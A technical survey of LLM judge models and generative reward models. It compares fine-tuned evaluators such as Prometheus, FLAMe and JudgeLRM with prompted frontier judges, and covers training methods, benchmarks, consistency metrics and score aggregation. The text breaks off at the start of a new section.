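# Fine-tuned judge models and generative reward models compared with prompted frontier judges

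## What a judge model is and the ways to obtain one

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that compares or scores the outputs of other language models. Developers use judges to rank systems, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to supply the reward signal when they train a new model. A judge is unnecessary when a program can check the answer, as it can with arithmetic or with code that has to pass a set of tests. But no program can check whether advice is sound or a refusal is fair. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give this as the reason training methods that did well on checkable reasoning tasks do not carry over easily to other chatbot requests.

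Traditionally, people judged the replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces training on human preferences to problems that are hard to specify, where people can often say which of two things they prefer but not write down why. Human judgment is slow and expensive to collect at scale (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *JudgeBench*), and it is not reproducible (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*). A judge model removes much of the cost but has faults of its own, including position bias, where the verdict depends on which reply comes first, and self-preference bias, where the judge favours text it wrote itself (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

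The following example applies to every type of judge. A user writes that a friend has been claiming a disability benefit while working for cash, and asks whether to report it. Reply A explains what might happen to the friend, notes that the user may not know the whole story, suggests talking to the friend first, and describes how to make a report if the user decides to. Reply B says that benefit fraud is a crime that other taxpayers pay for, and that the user should report it today. Both replies could be free of factual mistakes. Someone who gives great weight to loyalty and caution will prefer A, while someone who sees cheating a public fund as plainly wrong may well find A evasive. Choosing between them is a value-laden judgment, meaning it depends on what a person considers good, harmful or fair as well as on facts.

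A judge can evaluate two replies together or separately. In pairwise judging, it receives the question and both replies and names the better one, optionally with a written explanation (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*). In pointwise judging, it scores one reply at a time, for instance on Liu and colleagues' scale of whole numbers from 0 to 9. Singh and colleagues report that earlier research often found pairwise verdicts less noisy and closer to human preferences. But pointwise judging takes far fewer calls to the judge in training. If a model writes eight replies to each prompt, scoring them takes eight calls, while comparing every pair takes 28.

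### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number for a reply, with no written reasoning. To build one, developers commonly take a language model that can already follow instructions and add a single linear layer on top, which turns the network's last internal state into a number r. The training data are pairs of replies in which a rater has marked the better one. What connects the numbers to the marks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of comparisons:

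P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the model gives reply A a score of 1.3 and reply B a score of 0.5. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will pick A. Training raises the probability of the choices raters made. The loss on each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B.

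The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma, so a score of 1.3 means nothing by itself. The gap is also ambiguous, which matters for questions like the one about the friend. If 69 of 100 raters favour A because the public is divided over loyalty and fraud, the fitted gap is about 0.8. It would be about the same if all the raters shared one standard and applied it carelessly, so the gap does not distinguish moral disagreement from noise. The model also gives no reason for its score, and in its usual form it takes in only the prompt and the reply, without a rubric (written criteria, often with a description of each score level).

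### Judges that write

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model, often a frontier one, that gets its judging instructions in the prompt and has had no special training for judging. Zeng and colleagues describe it as a strong base model plus a prompting strategy. The simplest prompt asks only which reply is better. Others list rules, tell the model to write its own answer first and use it as a reference, or tell it to work out criteria for the particular question before comparing the replies. For the benefit question, a developer could add a line asking that replies leave the decision with the user, which favors A, or a line asking that they encourage people to report crime, which favors B. A judge's steerability is how much its verdicts change when its written criteria change.

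A fine-tuned judge has had further training on examples of judgments, which come from human raters or a stronger model. Training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another is called distillation. Tan and colleagues tested early fine-tuned judges including PandaLM, built on a LLaMA model of 7 billion parameters, and Prometheus 2, built on Mistral's open models. Singh and colleagues present the usual argument for fine-tuning, which is that a small model can match a larger prompted one and better resist common biases, such as a preference for long or stylish replies. Unlike a prompted judge, a fine-tuned judge learns its criteria from the judgments in its training data. In the benefit example, if the raters behind that data mostly liked replies such as A, the judge will probably lean towards A before it receives any instructions.

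A generative reward model judges by writing text, often reasoning first, and software then reads a verdict or score from that text. Given the two replies, it might write a paragraph on each and end with a 7 for A and a 4 for B. The term overlaps with the previous two because it describes what the model outputs, while "fine-tuned" describes how the developer obtained the model. Tan and colleagues note that the kind of judges they test can be seen as generative reward models, because developers can also use the judges' preferences to train other models. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms. A prompted judge whose scores feed into training does the same job as a model trained for that purpose, though not necessarily as well.

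Finally, a critic model writes out the flaws in a response and need not score anything. It might write that reply B assumes the friend is guilty based on one person's account, or that reply A never says plainly that fraud is wrong. A person or another judge then decides how much each flaw matters. The critique also depends on values, because seeing an omission as a flaw requires a standard of good advice.

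### How the training works

Three training methods recur in the literature on judges. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict example outputs token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a judge, the examples are written judgments.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but needs no separate reward model. It replaces the reward r with a constant times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), where π(y) is the probability the model being trained gives to output y and π_ref(y) is the probability a fixed reference copy gives to it.

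Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several outputs for the same prompt and each output earns a reward. Training makes outputs with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Developers can use GRPO to train a judge, rewarding it for matching a known label, or to train another model, using the judge's scores as the reward. The model trained on the judge's scores is called the trained model, or the policy in the technical literature.

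Singh and colleagues describe how each method builds its data from the same starting point, a set of items with a known right verdict. For SFT and DPO, a teacher model (GPT-4o in their own experiments) writes several judgments of each item, and the known verdict sorts these into correct and incorrect ones. SFT trains on the correct judgments alone, DPO on correct and incorrect ones side by side. Reinforcement learning can skip the teacher, since all it needs is a reward for the right verdict. The version in Liu and colleagues, for scores from 0 to 9, pays 1 for an exact match with the reference score and subtracts the squared error divided by 81. A judge that says 4 where the reference says 7 thus earns 0.89, and an output that is not a valid score earns −1. (They do use a teacher as well, for a first stage of distillation.)

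Sorting judgments in this way does little harm when the verdict is the answer to a mathematical problem. With the benefit question, however, if the label favours A, even a carefully argued judgment for B counts as incorrect, and DPO trains the judge away from it just as it would from an arithmetic error.

### How researchers test a judge

The most common measure is accuracy, the share of test items on which the judge's choice matches a reference label. When the judge compares two replies, random guessing scores 50%, and so does always choosing the first reply if the better one comes first half the time. Testers therefore often run every pair twice with the order swapped and count a success only when the judge is right both times, which Singh and colleagues call consistent accuracy. Under this rule, always choosing the first reply scores zero and random guessing scores 25%, so scores look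 low beside plain accuracy. Tan and colleagues are slightly more lenient when a judge may declare a tie. They count a right verdict in one order and a tie in the other as right, and contradictory verdicts as wrong.

Accuracy can also flatter a judge when one answer is much more frequent than the other. Suppose the human labels pass 90 replies out of 100 as acceptable. A judge that passes everything is right 90 times and has judged nothing. Chance-corrected measures of agreement deal with this. One of them is Krippendorff's alpha:

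alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement; the judge that passes everything scores about −0.05. Alpha also works for numerical scores. When disagreement is measured by squared distance, a 6 against a 7 lowers alpha slightly and a 1 against a 7 lowers it much more. Liu and colleagues use this version of alpha to compare their judges with the reference scores. Cohen's kappa, which is also common in tests of judges, corrects for chance agreement too.

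Much of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. The oldest is LLMBar, by Zeng and colleagues. Each of its 419 items has an instruction and two outputs, only one of which follows the instruction. One hundred items come from existing preference data after heavy filtering. In the other 319, the wrong output tends to be superficially appealing, with a more polished tone for example, and the team discarded candidates that a set of ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. Expert annotators agreed with each other on 94% of LLMBar items, compared with 66% and 63% for the annotators of two earlier preference datasets.

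JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of responses, with 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues took hard questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Because both responses come from the same model, a judge can infer little from their style about which is correct, though the set may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself.

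*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, Focus and Ties. Focus tests whether a judge notices off-topic replies. Ties has questions with several equally good answers, among which a judge should not show a strong preference. In the other five domains, the judge has to pick the one right reply out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests prompted judges on the benchmark by giving them the four replies in shuffled order, and leaves out Ties because it does not fit that format.

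The question about the friend would hardly fit in any of these sets. Zeng and colleagues changed or threw out pairs with no objectively better output, and JudgeBench includes only questions whose answers an algorithm can verify. The 450 safety items in RewardBench 2 come closest. Their labels are based on rubrics that GPT-4o applied to decide whether a reply complied with a request, and on a manual check of every item. Malik and colleagues say that they were conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it means that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how well a judge handles contested cases.

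Contested cases do not have a right answer in the same sense. A label on a value-laden item records someone's view. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, make this point formally for judgments of safety. They treat a message as having a category and a level of severity, which a written policy on what content is allowed maps to "safe" or "unsafe". The sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" belongs to the category of violence and hate at low severity, which their policy counts as safe. A policy that bars even neutral mentions of the subject would make the same sentence unsafe. In another of their examples, requests about alcohol are acceptable in some countries but not in others. A journalist also has to write about violence that a general chatbot may have to avoid.

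Accuracy on such items therefore means agreement with particular people or with a particular written policy. Sometimes the reference scores come from another language model instead. Liu and colleagues use scores from gpt-oss-120b, so their alpha measures how closely a small judge reproduces the scores of a large one.

Suppose that staff at a benefits office have labelled reply B as the better one, and a judge model picks A. The judge may have misread the replies, or it may have applied a counsellor's standards instead of the office's. Accuracy counts the same error either way, and Alloula and colleagues observe that a gap in agreement with human labels does not by itself show which of the two happened. Perfect agreement is ambiguous too, since the judge may be following the office's policy or may merely have similar preferences by default. Distinguishing these cases requires changing the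 written policy, relabelling the items to match, and checking whether the judge's verdicts change with them.

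## The case for training a dedicated evaluator on critiques and rubrics

Developers who train dedicated judges expect a small model to match a larger one because they see judging as a separate skill. A model can write good replies and still score other models' replies badly. Some early evidence supports this view. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) compared 1-to-5 scores from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with reference scores, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they show no such relation. The models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters reached only 0.49, 0.44 and 0.57. After training on example judgments, the 13-billion model reached 0.86. The untrained models also had trouble ending their judgments with a score that software could read.

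The other arguments are practical. A company testing an unreleased model may not want to send its outputs to a competitor's servers. The provider of a closed judge can also replace the model at any time, which makes old results hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues found that on one benchmark, GPT-4's June 2023 version correlated 0.93 with itself when they ran it again, but only 0.83 with the March version. Weights stored on one's own machine do not change in this way, but scores can still vary between runs. The team let Prometheus pick its words with some randomness because its feedback was poor without it.

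Cost is a weaker argument now than it was in 2023, when it was a strong one. The Prometheus paper put the cost of using GPT-4 to evaluate four model variants in four sizes, on 1,000 items, at more than $2,000. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 19,500 pairwise comparisons would cost less than $7 with a cheap commercial model. A small open judge still saves money compared with the most expensive models, and the saving could be large for someone who makes millions of judgments during training.

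### Collecting verdicts and critiques

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build a fine-tuned judge. Developers take instructions from an existing dataset and have several models answer them. People or a stronger model such as GPT-4 then judge the answers, often with a written explanation. Next, the developers design a prompt template for either comparing two replies or scoring one. Finally, they fine-tune an open model to produce the verdict, and any explanation, from the filled-in template.

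Four judges from 2023 show how much the ingredients can vary. The details in the table come from Huang and colleagues.

| Judge | Base model | Instructions and replies | Source of verdicts | Judging format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA | 52,000 public instructions, answered by five models | GPT-3.5 | Picks the better of two replies |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | Public instruction sets, answered by eleven models | GPT-4 | Scores two replies side by side |
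| Auto-J | Llama 2 chat | Existing preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena | People | Picks the better of two, or scores one |
| Prometheus | Llama 2 chat | GPT-4 wrote both | GPT-4 | Scores one reply against a rubric |

Each of these judges came close to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on its own developers' test set, but Huang and colleagues found them much weaker on test sets built by others. Auto-J also writes a critique along with its verdict. Prometheus differs most from the rest because its developers wanted users to supply their own criteria.

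### Prometheus and its thousand rubrics

Most judge models at the time evaluated replies against a single broad criterion, such as helpfulness. Kim and colleagues wanted a judge that could assess whether a reply was playful, suitable for a child, or formal enough to send to one's boss. No existing dataset covered so many criteria, so they had GPT-4 write one, the Feedback Collection.

The team first wrote 50 rubrics by hand. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time and asked it to write a new one and then reword it, so that the judge would be trained on similar criteria in different phrasings. Ten rounds of this brought the total to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that the rubric could sensibly apply to. A rubric about formality, for example, would hardly suit a request to solve an equation. For each of those 20,000 instructions, it wrote five replies, one for each score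 from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 training items.

Here GPT-4 received a score and then wrote a reply to fit it, whereas in PandaLM's data the teacher graded replies that various models had already written. This let the team balance both scores and reply lengths. Every score appears 20,000 times, so the judge cannot do well by favouring a common score, and replies average around 200 tokens at every score, so it cannot learn that longer means better. But a reply that GPT-4 wrote to deserve a 2 may not look much like the mediocre replies that real models produce.

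The input of a training item has four parts: the instruction, the reply to be scored, the rubric, and a reference answer that would earn a 5. The output is the feedback, then a fixed marker, then a whole-number score. An invented item might pair the earlier question about the friend's disability benefit with reply B, which tells the user to report the friend today, and with the criterion "Does the reply leave the decision with the user?" The rubric would describe each score, from 1 for a reply that orders the user to do something to 5 for one that sets out the options and leaves the choice open. The feedback would explain that reply B considers only one course of action, and the score would be 1 or 2. The training loss is computed only on the feedback and the score, so the model learns to judge and not to imitate the instructions or the replies.

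The team tested which of these parts mattered by training more 7-billion-parameter judges, each with one part missing. The full version reached a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores on new items. Removing the written feedback lowered this to 0.67, which supports the idea that critiques are worth collecting. Removing the reference answer lowered it most, to 0.64, and removing the rubric lowered it least, to 0.84, which is odd for a judge meant to follow rubrics. The rubric mattered more on criteria absent from the training data, where removing it lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.75. A likely reason for the small effect elsewhere is that GPT-4 wrote the reference answer to satisfy the rubric, so the answer already shows most of what the rubric requires. On a contested question, this gives whoever writes the reference answer a lot of influence. A reference answer that gently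 discusses the options will pull the judge towards reply A, regardless of the rubric.

Kim and colleagues also compared their judge with human scores on 45 items, each with a different rubric. Prometheus reached a correlation of 0.897, GPT-4 0.882 and GPT-3.5 0.392. With 45 items, the gap between Prometheus and GPT-4 is too small to be meaningful, and the test left out coding and mathematics, where the team says GPT-4 is hard to beat. Still, a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 at scoring to custom criteria. People who saw feedback from Prometheus and GPT-4 on the same reply preferred Prometheus's 59% of the time, and when they rejected it, the main reason was that it was too critical. On three benchmarks with instructions from other sources, Prometheus's scores followed GPT-4's much less closely.

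The Prometheus team also trained a judge on only 12 broad criteria from FLASK, an evaluation dataset. It scored hardly better than the untrained model on the custom rubrics (0.48 against 0.44), but it beat Prometheus on held-out FLASK items (0.52 against 0.47). Someone with a single fixed task may therefore do best to train a judge on that task, if they can pay for the labels.

### Merging a pointwise and a pairwise judge

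Prometheus could only score one reply at a time. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) can also compare two replies, and most of its training data came from the first model's dataset. Every instruction there already had five replies with scores from 1 to 5. Pairing them gives ten pairs per instruction, or 200,000 over the whole dataset, and the reply with the higher score wins. GPT-4 then wrote new feedback on what the two replies had in common and where they differed. Five annotators checked 200 samples and found that the feedback agreed with the verdict in 99.5% of them.

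The obvious next step is to train one model on both kinds of item. This worked worse than the team had expected, and on scoring it was worse than training on scores alone. So they trained two judges from the same base model, one for each format, and combined their weights:

θ_final = α · θ_d + (1 − α) · θ_p

Here θ_d and θ_p are the weights of the pointwise and pairwise judges, and α is between 0 and 1. When α is 0.5, each weight in the merged model is the average of the two judges' weights. The released models use a variant that randomly drops some of the differences between each judge's weights and the base model's, then enlarges the rest before averaging. The table gives results for the larger version, built on Mistral's Mixtral model. The pointwise column shows average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks, and the pairwise column shows average accuracy against human preferences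 on three others.

| How the developers obtained the judge | Pointwise correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting Mixtral, no training | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Training on the tested format only | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Training on both formats together | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merging the two separate judges | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Pairwise training alone added less than one percentage point to the prompted model's performance, while merging added more than four. The gain does not seem to come from the models' errors canceling out, because merging two judges trained on the same format with different random seeds made results slightly worse on average. Kim and colleagues say they do not know why merging works. Their best guess is that scoring and comparing are similar enough to combine but different enough that each adds something.

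Prometheus 2 also depends on the reference answer. On FLASK, the larger model's correlation with human scores fell from 0.56 with a reference answer to 0.41 without one, while GPT-4's fell only from 0.68 to 0.62. The developers acknowledge that Prometheus 2 can only give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between two replies. A proprietary model can rank five replies or work through a checklist if the prompt explains how, and the developers think a judge trained in one or two formats loses that flexibility.

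### Many human-labelled tasks, and the newer evaluators

Prometheus has many criteria, nearly all of them from GPT-4. FLAMe, which Vu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Foundational Autoraters*, instead gets its breadth from human evaluations published by earlier research projects. Its developers at Google collected more than 100 tasks, with over five million human judgments in total, and converted them all to one text format. They hoped that training on many kinds of human judgment would help the model do well on new tasks. Vu and colleagues reported that it beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 on many held-out tasks. The approach needs no teacher model for its verdicts, but published evaluations cover only what researchers have chosen to measure, which probably leaves out most of the criteria a particular user might care about.

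Several newer evaluators extend these recipes. M-Prometheus (2025), from the translation company Unbabel, applies the Prometheus method to many languages, using 480,000 items to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its developers claim strong results on multilingual tests of judges and on literary translation. JudgeLRM (2025) comes in the same two sizes but replaces supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Its developers report that it beats GPT-4 on the JudgeLM and PandaLM test sets and is well ahead of supervised judges of similar size. The JudgeLM win is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 produced that test set's answer key. Skywork-Critic (September 2024), with 8 billion parameters, picks the better of two replies. Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained their small judges partly with GRPO, and other teams have trained judges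 to apply whatever rubric they receive.

### Does training make a judge more consistent?

The claim that trained judges are steadier than untrained ones has its best support in the work of Feng and colleagues. They wanted a test without human labels, so they measured whether a judge agrees with itself. Their test, called SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs of answers per question. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and can choose either answer or declare a tie. The intra-pair instability index (IPI) for a question is

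IPI = (number of pairs with contradictory verdicts) / 15

and the overall index is the average over all questions. If a judge prefers the first answer and then, with the order swapped, again prefers whichever comes first, the two verdicts contradict each other. A tie in one order and a win in the other also counts as a contradiction. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 1, a judge that flips a coin between the two answers scores about 0.5, and a perfectly steady one scores 0.

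The answers in the easier set come from six models of very different ability. Those in the harder set all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences between them are small. The table shows the index for each trained judge and for the model its developers started from. A lower index is better.

| Judge | Easier set: base model | Easier set: trained judge | Harder set: base model | Harder set: trained judge |
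|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.687 | 0.490 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | 0.429 | 0.213 | 0.815 | 0.528 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.399 | 0.368 | 0.765 | 0.592 |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 0.221 | 0.125 | 0.573 | 0.440 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.687 | 0.757 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 0.429 | 0.369 | 0.815 | 0.643 |

M-Prometheus-3B contradicts itself on about 4 of the 15 pairs in the easier set, while its base model does so on about 8, no better than a coin flip. Training reduced the index in every row except JudgeLRM-3B's, which got worse on the harder set. Prometheus 2 also did worse than its untrained base model on the easier set's safety questions, a value-laden category, with an index of 0.337 against 0.226, but it improved on the harder safety questions.

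These gains do not establish that training made the judges more accurate. The index measures how consistent a judge is with itself, and lower is better, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would score close to 0. Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between the index and error rates on the adversarial part of LLMBar, but they computed it over thirteen prompted models. A trained judge may become more consistent only because it has learned a fixed habit, such as preferring longer answers.

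The choice of baseline matters even more. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model from 2025, scored 0.126 on the easier set and 0.388 on the harder one when prompted, with no training for judging. Only Skywork-Critic matched it on the easier set, and none of the trained judges did on the harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.072 and 0.250. The trained judges improved on the models they started from, but most of those models were older and weaker, and a developer choosing a judge today would compare it with a newer general model. A comparison of Qwen3-4B before and after the same kind of training would settle the matter, but the study does not include one.

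The Prometheus 2 paper had already reported something similar. It used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between three scoring runs on the same replies. On one benchmark, training raised alpha from 0.44 to 0.53 for the smaller model, while GPT-4 reached 0.83. The paper concluded that training on feedback "only slightly improves consistency" and advised starting from a large base model. The pairwise results were better. When the smaller model preferred B to A and C to B, it also preferred C to A 97.6% of the time, up from 87.1% for its base model and slightly above GPT-4's 95.7%.

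### Is the student limited by its teacher?

The most natural objection to training a judge on GPT-4's verdicts and critiques is that the judge can at best become a cheaper GPT-4 with the same mistakes. This objection is partly right.

Whether a student judge inherits its teacher's mistakes depends on whether those mistakes follow a pattern. If the teacher mislabels one item in ten at random, the correct label is still the most common one among similar items, so the student can learn it and end up more accurate than its training labels. But if the teacher gives extra credit to confident replies, the student will learn that bias too.

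Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on data written by GPT-4, appears to outperform GPT-4 as a judge. On Prometheus's own test data, including rubrics it had never seen, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4, which had produced those reference scores. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Prometheus having trained on the same kind of data, while GPT-4 did two different tasks, first writing replies to fit a score and later scoring replies it was given. Prometheus learned the real but narrow skill of identifying which score GPT-4 had written a reply to fit, and did this better than GPT-4 itself.

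Developers can also take verdicts from a source other than the teacher, as they do when they filter the teacher's explanations by known verdicts or use reinforcement learning. The quality of those verdicts then limits the judge. Feng and colleagues blame JudgeLRM's poor consistency on biases in its training data, so reinforcement learning does not remove biases that are in the labels. The question about the friend's benefit has no known correct verdict to filter by. Developers can use human verdicts, as with Auto-J and FLAMe, but the judge is then limited by the annotators' views and how carefully they worked.

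The Prometheus data limits a judge's outlook as much as its skill. GPT-4 wrote about 950 of the 1,000 rubrics, as well as the instructions, replies, reference answers and feedback. A judge trained on this data sees many criteria, but nearly always with GPT-4's idea of what a tactful or culturally sensitive reply looks like. The project has also only partly achieved the independence from closed models that motivated it. Anyone may use Prometheus 2 commercially, but OpenAI's terms of use cover the pairwise data behind it, which its developers intend for research only.

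## Generative reward models that reason before they score

A scalar reward model has to make its whole judgment in one pass through the network, and it outputs only a number. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it scores. For the question about the friend's disability benefit, it can write that good advice should explain the consequences and leave the decision with the user, note that reply B does neither, and then give a verdict. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the model can build on its own intermediate conclusions.

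*Think-J* (Huang, He et al., 2026) illustrates this with a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 from largest to smallest. One reply gives only the correct order. The other puts 9.11 first but presents the list in a neat sentence. A judge that answers at once may prefer the second reply for its neat wording, while a judge that first writes out that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 can then see that the second reply is wrong.

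How much reasoning before scoring helps depends on the question. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data. They tested both on RM-Bench, a benchmark where the two replies differ in small points of content and style is little help in telling which is better. The table shows accuracy in percent.

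| RM-Bench domain | Scalar model | Generative model before reinforcement learning | Generative model after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.9 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics | 71.1 | 85.0 | 90.9 |
| Code | 65.0 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| Safety | 94.8 | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Average | 75.7 | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Most of the generative model's lead comes from mathematics, and on safety the scalar model is slightly ahead. The scalar model also did better on new items from the same sources as the training data, where its rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.673 with the reference rankings (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse), against 0.588 for the generative model. On PPE Correctness, another unfamiliar benchmark, reinforcement learning lowered the generative model's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.0%, below the scalar model's 65.8%. Each result comes from a single run, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

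### Getting a number out of text

The simplest method is to have the model write a score in a fixed format, as in Prometheus. Whole-number scores produce many ties, since several decent replies may all get a 4 out of 5. But a language model also assigns a probability to every possible next token, and those probabilities give finer information than the written score.

One way to use them is to take the probability of a verdict token as the score. A judge of single replies can answer whether the reply is acceptable, and the probability of "Yes" becomes the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe the usual version for a judge that compares pairs. The trained model writes a reference reply by always picking its most probable next token. The judge compares each new reply with this reference, and the reward is

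r(x, o) = P(verdict = A | x, o, o_ref)

where x is the prompt, o is the new reply, shown to the judge as response A, and o_ref is the reference. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.8, the reward is 0.8.

The other way is the expected score, which is the sum of each possible score times its probability:

E = Σ s · P(s)

Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 5 gives reply A a 5% chance of a 2, 15% of a 3, 50% of a 4 and 30% of a 5. For reply B, the chances of scores 1 to 5 are 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 10%. The most likely score is 4 for both, so a judge that simply wrote its most likely score would call them equal. The expected scores differ:

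- Reply A: 2(0.05) + 3(0.15) + 4(0.50) + 5(0.30) = 4.05
- Reply B: 1(0.05) + 2(0.15) + 3(0.30) + 4(0.40) + 5(0.10) = 3.35

The average also hides how the judge's probability is spread across scores. A judge that puts nearly all its probability on 3 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both average about 3, and on a contested question the split may be more useful to know. Some commercial providers also withhold token probabilities. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), an early method for scoring text with GPT-4, estimated them by sampling 20 scores and counting how often each appeared.

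When a model reasons before it scores, the probability of its verdict token depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning concludes in favour of A, the model will almost certainly output "A", even if a second attempt would have favoured B. Measuring how firm the verdict is therefore requires sampling the reasoning more than once.

### What several votes add

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and gives five independent verdicts. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

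P = 10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Five votes would thus raise accuracy from 70% to 83.7% if each verdict had an independent 70% chance of being right on every question. Samples from one judge don't meet this condition, because some questions are hard for that judge every time. A judge that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half also averages 70%. Voting raises its accuracy to 99% on the first half but leaves it at 50% on the second, for a total of about 74.6%. On questions where a judge is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because a confident tone misleads it, the majority of five votes is right only 16% of the time.

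The gains in practice look more like the second calculation. DeepSeek-GRM is a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Averaging the scores from 32 judgments instead of using one raised its accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 86.0% to 88.5%. If the judgments were independent and each 86% accurate, a majority vote of only five would be correct about 98% of the time. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked their own system's errors by hand and found that voting often settled on plausible but wrong reasoning. Choosing among the samples with a small trained scoring model instead of a vote raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 72.8% to 78.4%.

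Votes on a value-laden question need even more care, because all five samples come from the same judge. If its training data leaned towards loyalty, all five verdicts on the benefit question will probably lean the same way, and a 5–0 result shows only that the judge is consistent.

### The first recipes

Two papers from 2024 introduced most of the ideas in use today, and both use the abbreviation GenRM. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trains models to check solutions to mathematics problems. The simpler version is given a problem and a proposed solution and learns, by ordinary next-token prediction, to answer "Yes" if the solution is correct and "No" if it isn't. The probability of "Yes" is the score. A second version writes a step-by-step check before answering. It is trained on checks written by a language model, filtered to keep only those that judged the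 solution correctly. At test time it samples several checks and averages the probability of "Yes".

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to human preferences between two replies. The model writes several judgments of each pair, which are sorted using the human label for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, as described above. The improved model can then write new judgments for another round of training. Mahan and colleagues reported that their models matched scalar models on data like the training data and beat them on unfamiliar data. Lee and colleagues' later comparison only partly supports this, since their scalar model was ahead on familiar data and the results on unfamiliar data were mixed.

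### Rewarding the right verdict

In 2025, developers moved to reinforcement learning, encouraged by DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length from rewards for correct final answers. For a judge, a preference label can serve as the correct answer, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning led to the matching verdict.

In *Think-J*, for example, Huang and colleagues first gave the judge some ability to reason through supervised fine-tuning on only 707 preference pairs, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They drew 10,000 pairs from a public dataset and kept the 1,496 that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. Removing near-duplicates and checking the labels left 707.

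The second stage has two versions. In the offline version, a helper model receives a pair and the verdict the judge did not choose, and writes reasoning that leads to that verdict. Each pair then has a correct and an incorrect judgment for DPO. The online version uses GRPO with a reward in three parts. A verdict that matches the label earns 1, badly formatted output loses 0.5, and a third term compares how strongly the judge says it prefers the winner with a reference strength. The strength scale runs only from 1 to 3 because the judge drifted towards extreme scores during training. Longer reasoning is not rewarded because it did not reliably make the judge more accurate.

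Four other systems from 2025 use the same kind of reward but have the judge write different things:

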